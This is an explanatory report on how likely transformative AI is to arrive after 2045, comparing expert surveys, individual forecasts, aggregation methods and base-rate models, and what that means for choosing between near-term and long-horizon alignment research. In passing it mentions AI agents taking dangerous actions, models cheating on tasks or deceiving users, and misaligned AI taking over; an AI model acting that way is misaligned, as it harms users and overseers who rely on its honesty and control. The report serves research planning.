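# How likely transformative AI is to arrive only after several decades, and what that means for alignment research priorities

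## What is forecast and what counts as late arrival

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and keep pursuing them as the systems grow more capable. Some work on today's systems, while others develop theory that may take many years to become useful. The value of each kind of work depends partly on how soon AI becomes powerful enough to change civilisation. Nobody knows when that will happen, so forecasters spread their probability over many years, and many put a sizeable share on dates two decades or more away.

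Suppose a researcher has two offers at the end of 2026. One is to build a monitor that flags dangerous actions by AI agents, which a company could be running by the end of 2028. The other is to develop a mathematical theory of how an AI system's goals change as it learns and modifies itself, which may take fifteen years, until about 2041. If AI transforms the world in 2030, the theory will be eleven years too late, unless AI systems finish it sooner. If the transformation comes in 2050, the theory will have nine years to be useful, but the monitor, designed for the agents of the late 2020s, may not work with any system still in use. Tsvi argues in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* that people working to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss) put too much of their effort into plans that help only if advanced AI comes within ten years.

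Forecasts made now start from AI systems that are already strong. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which had been open for 167 years, although human researchers still set the agenda for such work. The best models often finish software tasks that would take a professional a day or more. They do much worse at messy practical work such as running a shop or a café. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin described their progress on such work by July as a move from "catastrophic failure to mere failure".

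### The milestones

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes much of the apparent disagreement about dates to people forecasting different events.

The broadest of these events is transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because readers tended to imagine something much milder, Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, which show a far larger effect from the industrial revolution than from the Black Death or either world war. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, sets a threshold that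 is easier to plan around. It is met by AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, has doubled the global rate of technological progress, or has made half of all people permanently unemployable. Ord chose this point because plans that mature after it are likely to meet heavy disruption. That makes it the relevant date for choosing between research projects, so from here on transformative AI means AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress or by being able to take over if misaligned.

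Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas, but people set the threshold differently. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg describes minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including inventing new scientific theories, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI.

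Survey writers coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) to avoid arguments about what "human-level" means, but two surveys define it differently. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked experts about machines that can practise most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert replied that they did not know what a "typical human" is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) uses a much stricter definition, requiring unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that did most jobs as well as an average worker, but at twice the cost, would meet the first definition and fall well short of the second.

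Grace and colleagues also asked about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. This looks like nearly the same event as their HLMI, since occupations consist of tasks. Yet in autumn 2023 the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and only in 2116 for full automation of labour. Different groups answered the two questions (1,714 researchers for HLMI and 774 for labour), but the gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but they suspect that some respondents thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or had in mind the year when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions told them to consider feasibility alone. Wording mattered a great deal even when the definition of HLMI stayed the same. Respondents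 who had to give a probability for fixed years put the median for HLMI 34 years away, while those who had to give a year for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

Other forecasters pick narrower events that are easier to recognise. One is full automation of remote work, which excludes robotics. In one common version, AI can replace 99% of the jobs that people now do entirely remotely. Another is the arrival of an automated coder, which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later milestone is AI R&D automation, when AI systems can do the work of AI researchers and engineers without them. Many forecasters watch this milestone closely because AI that improves AI could bring every later one forward.

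A forecaster can give quite different dates for these events without contradiction. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt forecasts "parity" in AI research, meaning that a leading AI company would lose more by going back to the AI of 2020 than by firing every human researcher and programmer. His median date is early 2031 for this milestone and late 2034 for the same kind of parity across chip-making, mining, construction, other physical industry, and warfare. Quoting "Greenblatt's timeline" without naming the milestone can therefore mislead readers by almost four years.

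Some forecasts also assume that nothing will interrupt progress. The AI Futures Project now gives its dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and no government slows it. Grace and colleagues told respondents to the HLMI question to assume that science continues without major disruption. Because such interruptions would delay AI, these forecasts understate the chance of late arrival.

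### A timeline as a distribution

A timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which a stated milestone is reached. The table shows an invented timeline for transformative AI, as a forecaster might give it at the end of 2026.

| Period | Probability of arrival in the period | Cumulative probability by its end | Survival probability at its end | Average hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
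| 2027–2028 | 8% | 8% | 92% | 4.1% |
| 2029–2031 | 21% | 29% | 71% | 8.3% |
| 2032–2035 | 21% | 50% | 50% | 8.4% |
| 2036–2045 | 20% | 70% | 30% | 5.0% |
| 2046–2065 | 15% | 85% | 15% | 3.4% |
| 2066–2100 | 7% | 92% | 8% | 1.8% |
| After 2100 or never | 8% | | | |

The cumulative probability is the running total of the column before it. By the end of 2035, the forecaster gives 8 + 21 + 21 = 50%, which makes that date the median, the point that splits the probability in half. The mode is the single most likely year. If the probability within each period is spread evenly, the years 2029 to 2031 get 7 percentage points each, more than any others, so the mode lies there, even though the forecaster thinks it 71% likely that those years will pass without transformative AI. The 80% interval runs from the year when the cumulative probability reaches 10% to the year when it reaches 90%, which here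 is from early 2029 to about 2090. The forecaster cannot give an average date, because the forecast includes some probability that transformative AI never arrives.

Survival probability is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by a given year, or 100% minus the cumulative probability. The hazard rate is the chance of arrival in a given year, provided it has not happened before:

hazard rate in year *t* = probability of arrival in year *t* ÷ survival probability at the end of year *t* − 1

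The last column of the table shows the hazard rate, which is the constant yearly rate that would reduce the survival probability from its value at the start of a period to its value at the end. For 2032 to 2035 the rate is 8.4%, since 71% × (1 − 0.084)⁴ is about 50%. Between 2029–2031 and 2032–2035, the yearly probability of arrival falls from 7 percentage points to a little over 5, but the hazard rate barely changes because the survival probability is also lower.

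The forecaster can also use survival probability to revise the table as time passes. At the end of 2026, the chance of arrival after 2045 is 30%. Suppose 2035 ends without transformative AI and the forecaster has learned nothing else. Arrival by 2035, which had half of the original probability, is now ruled out, so the chance of arrival after 2045 rises to 30 out of 50, or 60%.

The invented timeline is skewed to the right, rising quickly to a peak and then falling slowly. Real timelines tend to have the same shape, partly because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but could be arbitrarily far in the future. Delays in successive steps also add to the skew, and can make the median for the whole sequence longer than the sum of the medians for each step. Suppose transformative AI needs two breakthroughs in sequence, each independently taking two years with probability 60% and twenty years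 with probability 40%. The median for each breakthrough is two years, but the median for the pair is 22 years, because both go quickly only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Greenblatt describes the same effect in his own numbers. His medians for AI research parity and for AI that outdoes top experts are about 3.5 years apart, though he thinks the step between them would most likely take about 1.75 years if parity comes before 2035. The AI Futures Project adds that the tail is long because computing power and the research workforce grow more slowly in the later years of its model.

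A forecast can have an early median and still put substantial probability on late arrival. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, has a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His distribution, as reproduced by Ord, puts more than a tenth of its probability after 2050.

### How the meaning of "late" has moved

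"Short" and "long" timelines have no fixed meaning in this debate, as Toner (2025), a former OpenAI board member, points out in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. Toner recalls that before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people with short timelines argued that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within perhaps 10 or 20 years, and that preparation should begin because it could take that long. People with long timelines replied that nothing suggested such AI would come in the next 30 years, so the work could wait. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote thousands of words to defend the claim that such AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. By the time of Toner's essay, many people who had argued for long timelines expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which used to count as a short timeline.

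People urging preparation have also moved their forecasts earlier. In 2021, Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, written to persuade readers to take the prospect seriously, put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at about 50%. Few people in the field would now choose a median that late, and in July 2026 Wiblin offered 2036 as an example of a late date. One reader of Toner's essay objected that this shift has happened only in technology circles, and described a room of computational physicists who laughed when someone asked whether AI might soon take their jobs. The objection is fair about who has changed their minds, but it gives no reason to trust the physicists' dates over anyone else's.

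Because the meaning of "late" drifts, this report uses a fixed year and defines late arrival as transformative AI arriving after 2045, about two decades or more from now. The late tail is the share of a timeline's probability that falls after 2045 or on no arrival at all, and it is 30% in the invented table. The year suits the researcher's choice because a theory that takes fifteen years to develop, if begun now, would be ready around 2041, leaving a few years to put it into use. The tail includes no arrival because some forecasters take that possibility seriously. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median of 50 years for AI that could sustain itself without people, and a 10 or 20% chance that it never comes.

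### Near-term work and long-horizon research

The payoff lag of a piece of research is the time between starting it and its first real use in making AI safer. Near-term work is safety work on existing or imminent systems that is meant to be usable within about two years. It includes the monitor in the opening example, a second AI model that reads what an agent does and passes suspicious actions to a person for review. It also includes pre-release tests that measure how often a model cheats on its tasks or deceives its users.

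Long-horizon research is alignment research that would take about ten years or more to become useful if people did all the work themselves. The standard example is agent foundations, which tries to define mathematically what it means to have goals, form beliefs and make decisions. Textbook decision theory mostly treats the decision-maker as separate from the world it acts on, but an AI system is part of that world, can change its own program, and may have to judge whether a smarter successor will keep its goals. Researchers in agent foundations look for concepts that still make sense under those conditions, and they can't predict how long this will take. Another example is the search for a theory of why trained neural networks behave as they do in situations unlike their training, precise enough to guarantee some property of a system before anyone turns it on.

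Much useful work takes between two and ten years. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from the first plan to a real effect on its readers, and a doctorate takes about as long. His example of founding a field is AI governance. When he first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by the term, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners whom governments ask for advice.

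## How much probability forecasters give to late arrival

Published forecasts give late arrival a probability of anywhere from almost zero to about 80%. In early 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come "almost certainly no later than 2030" (quoted in Ord's essay for Forethought). At the other extreme, one way of combining the answers to a 2023 survey of AI researchers gives a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all human work by 2048.

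Few forecasters say how likely they think late arrival is. Most give a median, and some add quartiles, the dates by which they put the chance of arrival at 25% and 75%. Many of the figures below are therefore calculated from those dates, and some are only upper limits. For instance, someone who gives a 25% chance of arrival after October 2036 can give at most a 25% chance of arrival after 2045.

Three of the sources report survey results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events). In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) recalculated the results of the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues,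 the third in a series from the research group AI Impacts. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the answers of 59 people who attended a 2026 meeting on existential risk. The table also includes forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and from several individuals.

| Forecast | Date | Milestone | Median | Probability after 2045 or 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, asked about occupations (Adamczewski) | Autumn 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2110s | About 80% after 2051 |
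| AI researchers, tasks and occupations combined (Adamczewski) | Autumn 2023 | All tasks or occupations | 2073 | 80% after 2048 |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | About 2057 | About 69% after 2045, 60% after 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Same | After 2047 | 60% after 2047 |
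| AI researchers, asked about tasks (Adamczewski) | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 50% after 2047 |
| Ege Erdil (Forethought) | Quoted in 2026 | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | 50% after 2045 |
| Toby Ord (Forethought) | 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | About 38% after 2045, 33% after 2050 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo (Forethought) | 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 10–24% after 2045, just over 10% after 2050 |
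| Forecasters on Metaculus | October 2026 | First general AI system | November 2030 | Under 25% after 2045 |
| A third forecaster at the AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated coder | Before 2030 | Under 20% after 2045 |
| Ryan Greenblatt (Redwood Research) | March 2026 | Parity in AI research; parity in physical industry and war | Early 2031; late 2034 | Under 50% after 2045 for both |
| AI safety leaders (*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*) | February 2026 | Machines could do over 90% of the jobs of 2025 | 2033 | No more than 50% after 2045 for any respondent |
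| Shane Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 | Under 35% after 2045 |

Respondents to the large surveys give late arrival much more probability than people who forecast AI or work on its safety do, but the rows of the table describe different events. Grace and colleagues set a higher bar than transformative AI, which does not require machines to beat people at every task or occupation. The automated coder and minimal AGI are lower bars. Opinions about when transformative AI will arrive therefore probably differ less than the table suggests.

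### Working through the LEAP figures

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. It then asked them in which year this would happen, supposing that it does. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

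The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. The median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The Forecasting Research Institute summarised these answers as a median forecast of AGI by 2050, but that date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. The probability of agreement by 2050 is

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

so 60% remains for later dates. Of that, 40 percentage points fall between 2050 and 2100, and 20 points on no agreement before 2100. The unconditional median falls where the conditional probability reaches 0.50 ÷ 0.80, or 62.5%, halfway between the 50% point in 2050 and the 75% point in 2065. If the probability rises in a straight line between them, the median falls in about 2057. The same method gives a 31% chance by 2045 and a late tail of 69%.

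These results are approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians, and the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Suppose three panellists give chances of 60%, 80% and 95% that the panel will agree before 2100, and chances of 50%, 30% and 90% that, if it does, it will do so by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, whose product is 40%. But the panellists' overall chances of agreement by 2050 are 30%, 24% and about 86%, with a median of 30%. Multiplying each panellist's two answers before taking the median would avoid the problem.

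Panellists were also forecasting each other's opinions. A majority might recognise AGI only several years after it arrives, or keep arguing about the definition, and either would make late agreement more likely than late arrival. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* criticised an earlier question about the panel's opinions. Panellists had forecast what share of the panel would choose a slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best description of 2030, and the institute reported their answers as probabilities. A panellist who is sure that 30% of colleagues will choose the rapid scenario should answer 30%, even if they think rapid progress has almost no chance of happening. The institute reworded its report after the criticism, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids that mistake by asking for a probability,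 but its answer still depends on what the panel comes to believe.

Answers to another question in the same wave suggest a smaller late tail. Panellists gave probabilities for how important AI will have become by 2040, on a scale from one to ten where electricity is an eight and agriculture a nine. On average, experts gave 24% to level nine and 11% to level ten, or a 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture. That level of importance is close to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. The AGI answers imply only about a 22% chance of agreement by the same year. Some of the difference may come from averaging, since a few very high answers raise a mean more than a median. Even so, the 69% is not a reliable measure of the panel's late tail for transformative AI.

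### What individual forecasters expect

Ord has a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% interval from three to 100 years, which leaves a 10% chance that it arrives after about 2126 or never. He doesn't give a figure for 2045, but if the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve on each side of the median, with the two halves fitted to his three-year and 100-year points, the chance of arrival is about 38% after 2045 and 33% after 2050. The fitted curve also gives a 21% chance of arrival within five years, which matches Ord's estimate of about one in five.

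Kokotajlo's distribution is earlier but also wide. Ord divides it by US presidential terms, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% from January 2037 onwards. A little over 10% falls after 2050, so Kokotajlo's probability of late arrival must be between 10% and 24%. His distribution has a longer tail for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A reader commenting on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* noted that in January 2026 Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. The interval for Eli Lifland, his colleague at the AI Futures Project, ran from 2028 to 2165.

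Their AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August revision made the project's dates slightly earlier again. A third forecaster joined for that revision and found the project's model too confident. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. The forecaster cut these to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unknown problems, which roughly doubled the chance of arrival after 2034. All of these dates assume that no government slows development.

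A forecaster's median alone reveals little about the probability they give to late arrival. Greenblatt's median for parity in physical industry and war is late 2034, which is compatible with either a 5% or a 45% chance of late arrival. In Redwood Research's account, Greenblatt gives a 30% chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028, and about 26% for full automation, where firing every human researcher would slow the work by only about 5%. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's medians for similar milestones are earlier, at early 2030 for AI research and mid-2032 for physical production. Greenblatt describes his own numbers as unstable and had shifted them toward later dates in the week before publishing. In November 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at a provisional 65%, which leaves 35% for all later dates but does not show how much of that falls after 2045.

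In October 2026, about 1,900 Metaculus forecasters had a median of November 2030 for the first general AI system, with quartiles in March 2028 and October 2036. A year earlier, the median on the same question, which Anthony (2020) opened, was June 2033 and the upper quartile was June 2045. Forecasters therefore gave about a 25% chance of arrival after June 2045 in October 2025 and a smaller chance a year later, although the quartiles don't show how much smaller. *When will the first general AI system be devised* requires, among other things, that the system can reliably pass a two-hour conversation test against judges who try to expose it. A system could do that without transforming civilisation. Metaculus forecasters also expect about 28 months between a weaker form of AGI and superintelligence, with an upper quartile of almost ten years.

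The 59 safety leaders appear to agree much more closely than the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Half of the leaders' medians fall between 2031 and 2036, and the latest is 2045, while the middle half of the researchers' medians ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. But the organisers collected each leader's 50% date, and one commenter pointed out that the spread of these dates doesn't show how uncertain each person is. Every leader could have a median near 2033 and still give a 30% chance to arrival after 2045. Other commenters objected that people who expect AGI to be far away are less likely to work on AI safety or to be invited to such a meeting.

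### How survey methods change the tail

The 2023 AI Impacts survey shows how much the probability forecasters give to late arrival can depend on wording and arithmetic. Its organisers wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Half of those asked each question about dates gave probabilities for fixed years, and the rest gave years for fixed probabilities. The organisers assigned the versions at random, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so any large difference in the answers should come from the wording.

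For machines that can do every task, the fixed-year group gave a median 30% chance of arrival within 20 years, by 2043. The fixed-probability group's median date for a 50% chance was also 2043. The implied probability of arrival after 2043 was therefore 70% in the first group and 50% in the second. Neither way of asking is clearly neutral. Respondents who have never thought about 2043 may start from a small probability and adjust upward. Those who have to name a year for a 50% chance may start from the present and not move far enough into the future.

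Asking about occupations rather than tasks made a bigger difference. The fixed-year group gave a median chance of 2% that machines would be able to do every occupation within 20 years, and 10% within 50. The group asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 70 years away. These answers explain the gap between the published medians of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Adamczewski argues that the two questions are similar enough to produce one headline number. In practice, most people see the tasks forecast, which gives less probability to late arrival. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the survey and found that six gave only the tasks date, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither.

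Adamczewski's preferred estimate gives both questions equal weight and puts the probability of full automation at 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This makes the probability of late arrival close to 80%, compared with about 50% if only the question about tasks is used. A single estimate is harder to quote selectively, but it is not obviously a better guide to transformative AI. Some respondents may have wrongly allowed for adoption by employers, and averaging does not correct their answers.

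Survey analysts can combine forecasts by averaging the years that respondents gave for each probability, or the probabilities they gave for each year. Averaging years fails because a few people give enormous numbers. When respondents estimated how many years it would take for AI to have a 50% chance of doing every task, the mean answer was 1,310 and the median was 20.

Averaging probabilities is safer, but there are several ways to do it. Suppose that one expert gives a 2% chance of late arrival and another gives 50%:

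- The arithmetic mean is (2 + 50) ÷ 2 = 26%.
- The median of two numbers is their midpoint, so it is also 26%.
- For the geometric mean of odds, each probability *p* becomes odds of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). The experts' odds are 1/49 and 1. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives 1/7, or one chance for to seven against, which is a probability of 12.5%.

The median and the mean can differ once there are three experts. If the third gives 10%, the mean is about 21%, the median 10% and the geometric mean of odds about 12%.

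The geometric mean of odds also responds more strongly to extreme forecasts. If the first of the original two experts lowers their forecast from 2% to 0.02%, the mean only falls from 26% to 25%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 12.5% to 1.4%. That larger drop is reasonable if the expert has good grounds for near-certainty, but a serious error if they are overconfident. Adamczewski could not use this method on the survey because many respondents gave 0% or 100%. A single such answer forces the combined figure to the same extreme, and the figure is undefined if both occur.

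Grace and colleagues combined respondents' forecasts using the arithmetic mean. Adamczewski used the median, with very low confidence that this was an improvement. Most respondents gave a low probability of full automation in the next few decades, but a minority gave a high one. That minority raises the mean but hardly affects the median, so using the median gives a higher probability that full automation will not have arrived by 2045. Most respondents were nearly certain that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2500, but a group of doubters lowers the mean. Using the median therefore leaves less probability for arrival in the far future or not at all.

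Curve fitting mattered much less. Each respondent gave three points, such as dates for 10%, 50% and 90%, and the analysts needed a full curve through them. Earlier analyses used a gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable numbers and so usually can't match all three points exactly. The fitting method sometimes ignored the third point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, reducing the chance of a later date from 10% to one in 5,000. Adamczewski replaced these curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. The combined results barely changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

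Whichever method is used, a combined estimate also hides wide disagreement among researchers. In Adamczewski's combined estimate, a quarter of researchers gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, advises readers to treat the answers as rough estimates.

### Whether disagreement calls for a broad forecast

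Intelligent, well-informed people who know the same evidence have disagreed for years about when transformative AI will arrive, and Ord thinks this disagreement should change what each of them believes. Someone who confines their forecast to a few years must think it very unlikely that people with forecasts outside that range understand the matter better. But if those people are equally capable judges, they will be right in about half of such disputes. They also come from different fields, and no single person can properly assess all of their evidence. Ord concludes that nearly everyone should spread their probability widely.

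He adds that many people in the dispute already do so. The research group Epoch AI collected leading estimates in 2023, and every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil had very different medians that year, but their distributions overlapped substantially. Ord suggests that a mixture of the three would be a reasonable forecast. A mixture takes the arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities, weighted by each expert's chance of being right, so it keeps the tails that a median or a geometric mean of odds may shrink.

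In the table, Kokotajlo gives late arrival a probability of 10–24%, and Erdil gives it 50%. An equal mixture of their forecasts gives 30–37%. Adding Amodei, who gives it about zero, lowers this to 20–25% when all three forecasts are weighted equally. Ord's argument therefore supports a wide distribution more firmly than it supports any particular probability of late arrival, because that probability depends on whose forecasts are included.

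One objection is that some of the disagreement is only about definitions. If Kokotajlo is forecasting expert-level AI and Erdil is forecasting the automation of all remote work, combining their answers partly mixes two different events and makes the resulting forecast too wide. Adamczewski even allows that a purist might say the researchers have unstable opinions rather than conflicting ones, because their answers depend so much on wording.

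Experts disagree even when they answer exactly the same question. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave different forecasts in 2023 for the same milestone, AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. In the fixed-year version of the AI Impacts question about tasks, the middle 70% of answers for a 20-year horizon ranged from 4% to 75%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that a quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, and another quarter gave no more than 30%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a white paper on the answers of 339 experts, attributes about half of the variance in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Clearer definitions would narrow the combined distribution of forecasts,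 but they wouldn't eliminate the disagreement or the uncertainty.

The other objection is that forecasters are not equally reliable, so Ord's assumption that each side is right half the time may be wrong. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found that superforecasters and most AI experts had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, which is a reason to give less weight to the long timelines common in surveys. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people with short and long timelines did about equally well on questions about that year. Success on one-year questions is also weak evidence about whether AI will still not be transformative in 2045, because a forecaster can predict the next set of benchmark results correctly and still misjudge what remains after them.

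Forecasters also influence one another, so counting how many agree is misleading. In the AI Futures Project's August revision, Kokotajlo lengthened one of his estimates partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among people who had worked separately. The same caution applies to the 59 safety leaders, many of whom read the same memos before their meeting.

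Giving Kokotajlo more weight than Erdil lowers the probability of late arrival, but the weights must be very unequal to make it negligible. Someone who thinks Kokotajlo is three times as likely as Erdil to be right should still put the probability of late arrival between 20% and 31%. They would have to give Erdil less than a one-in-eight chance of being right to bring it below 15%, even using Kokotajlo's lowest probability of late arrival, 10%.

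## Estimating late arrival from base rates and growth of inputs

The estimated probability of late arrival varies widely depending on which forecasters are counted, so some researchers have tried to derive a timeline without asking anyone for a date. One method starts from how long ambitious research usually takes. Another estimates how much computing power transformative AI would need and when a developer could afford it. A third bases the chance of arrival in each year, given that it has not happened yet, on the growth of spending, chips and staff. All three methods still need judgement, but they make it easier to see which assumptions the probability of late arrival depends on.

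### How long ambitious research takes

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since AI research began in 1956 and had since learned only how much effort was going into it and that nobody had yet built AGI. AGI here means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

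Davidson treats research as a series of trials. In the simplest version a trial is one calendar year, and every year has the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster chooses a first-trial probability *p*, the chance of success in the first year, and lowers the estimate after each failure. The mathematician Laplace's classic rule for such problems sets *p* at one half. Someone using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and 91% within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson keeps the form of the rule but uses a much smaller *p*. After *m* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

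1 ÷ (1/*p* + *m*)

and the chance that the next *n* trials all fail is

(1/*p* − 1 + *m*) ÷ (1/*p* − 1 + *m* + *n*)

Davidson's central value for *p* is 1/300. There have been 70 failed years from 1957 to 2026, so the chance of success in 2027 is 1 in 370. The chance of failure in every one of the next 20 years is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 388/389. Everything cancels except 369/389, which is about 95%. This leaves about a 5% chance of AGI by the end of 2046.

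The result depends mainly on *p*, and there is little evidence for any particular value. Davidson lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields reached in a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out failures. Well-known mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year, though proving a conjecture may not be much like building AGI. Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak and favours a range for *p* from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives a 2% to 11% chance of AGI by 2046. Even Laplace's rule gives only 22%, so all of these choices put at least 78% of the probability after 2046.

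Calendar years ignore how much work people do in them. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have ever spent on AI. The total for a typical research field might grow by 4.3% a year, but Davidson estimates about 11% for AI, which gives AI about 2.5 times as many trials per year. The 70 past years then count as 175 ordinary ones and the next 20 as 50:

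(299 + 175) ÷ (299 + 175 + 50) = 90%

The chance of AGI by 2046 rises to about 10%. It less than doubles, even though there are 2.5 times as many trials, because faster growth also means more trials have already failed.

A trial can also be a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run so far. On Davidson's central assumptions, a tenfold increase counts for about as much as eleven ordinary years of research. Davidson's central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were 4% with trials defined by calendar years, 8% by researchers and 15% by computing power. The computing-power figure is high partly because Davidson gave some weight to the idea that serious attempts began only when computers approached the power of the brain, in which case most of the earlier failures don't count.

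Davidson gave the three definitions equal weight and set aside an initial 10% for AGI being impossible. His combined probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) puts the probability by 2050 at about 11%, which leaves 89% for later dates.

The distribution has a heavy tail because every failure is evidence that the problem is harder than it seemed. With *p* at 1/300 and calendar years as trials, the survival probability is 50% after another 369 years and still 11% after 3,000. If the hazard rate stayed at 1 in 370, the survival probability after 3,000 years would be 0.03%.

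Davidson's calculation gives little support to the argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have tried for decades and failed. In his calculation, 70 failures lower the chance for the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Karnofsky explains that because people have been trying only for decades, the next few decades could add a great deal to the total effort, whereas they would add little if people had been trying for thousands of years. Almost all of the 95% comes from the choice of *p*, a judgement about how hard AGI looked before anyone tried.

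The main objection is that the method leaves out direct evidence of how close AGI is. Davidson acknowledged this, and in 2021 thought it made the near-term figures too high, because the best AI systems were clearly far from AGI. Today the same omission probably makes them too low, because someone isolated since 1956 would not know what AI agents can already do. Moving from a 5% chance of arrival by 2045 to the 62% implied by Ord's forecast requires evidence about 30 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Current AI systems may well be evidence of that strength, so the 95% chance that AGI does not arrive by 2045 is better used as a starting point than as a forecast.

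A commenter under *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless, arguing that the "first trial" of AGI is not a clear event and has no sensible probability. The first trial is indeed vague, but Davidson chose *p* by asking how likely success would be within 50 or 100 years of effort, which is easier to judge than the chance of success in 1957.

### When developers could afford enough computing power

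Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) used evidence about AI itself to estimate when developers could afford to build transformative AI, assuming they could do so by training one very large model. It was the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s, but its median of about 2050 is now mainly of historical interest.

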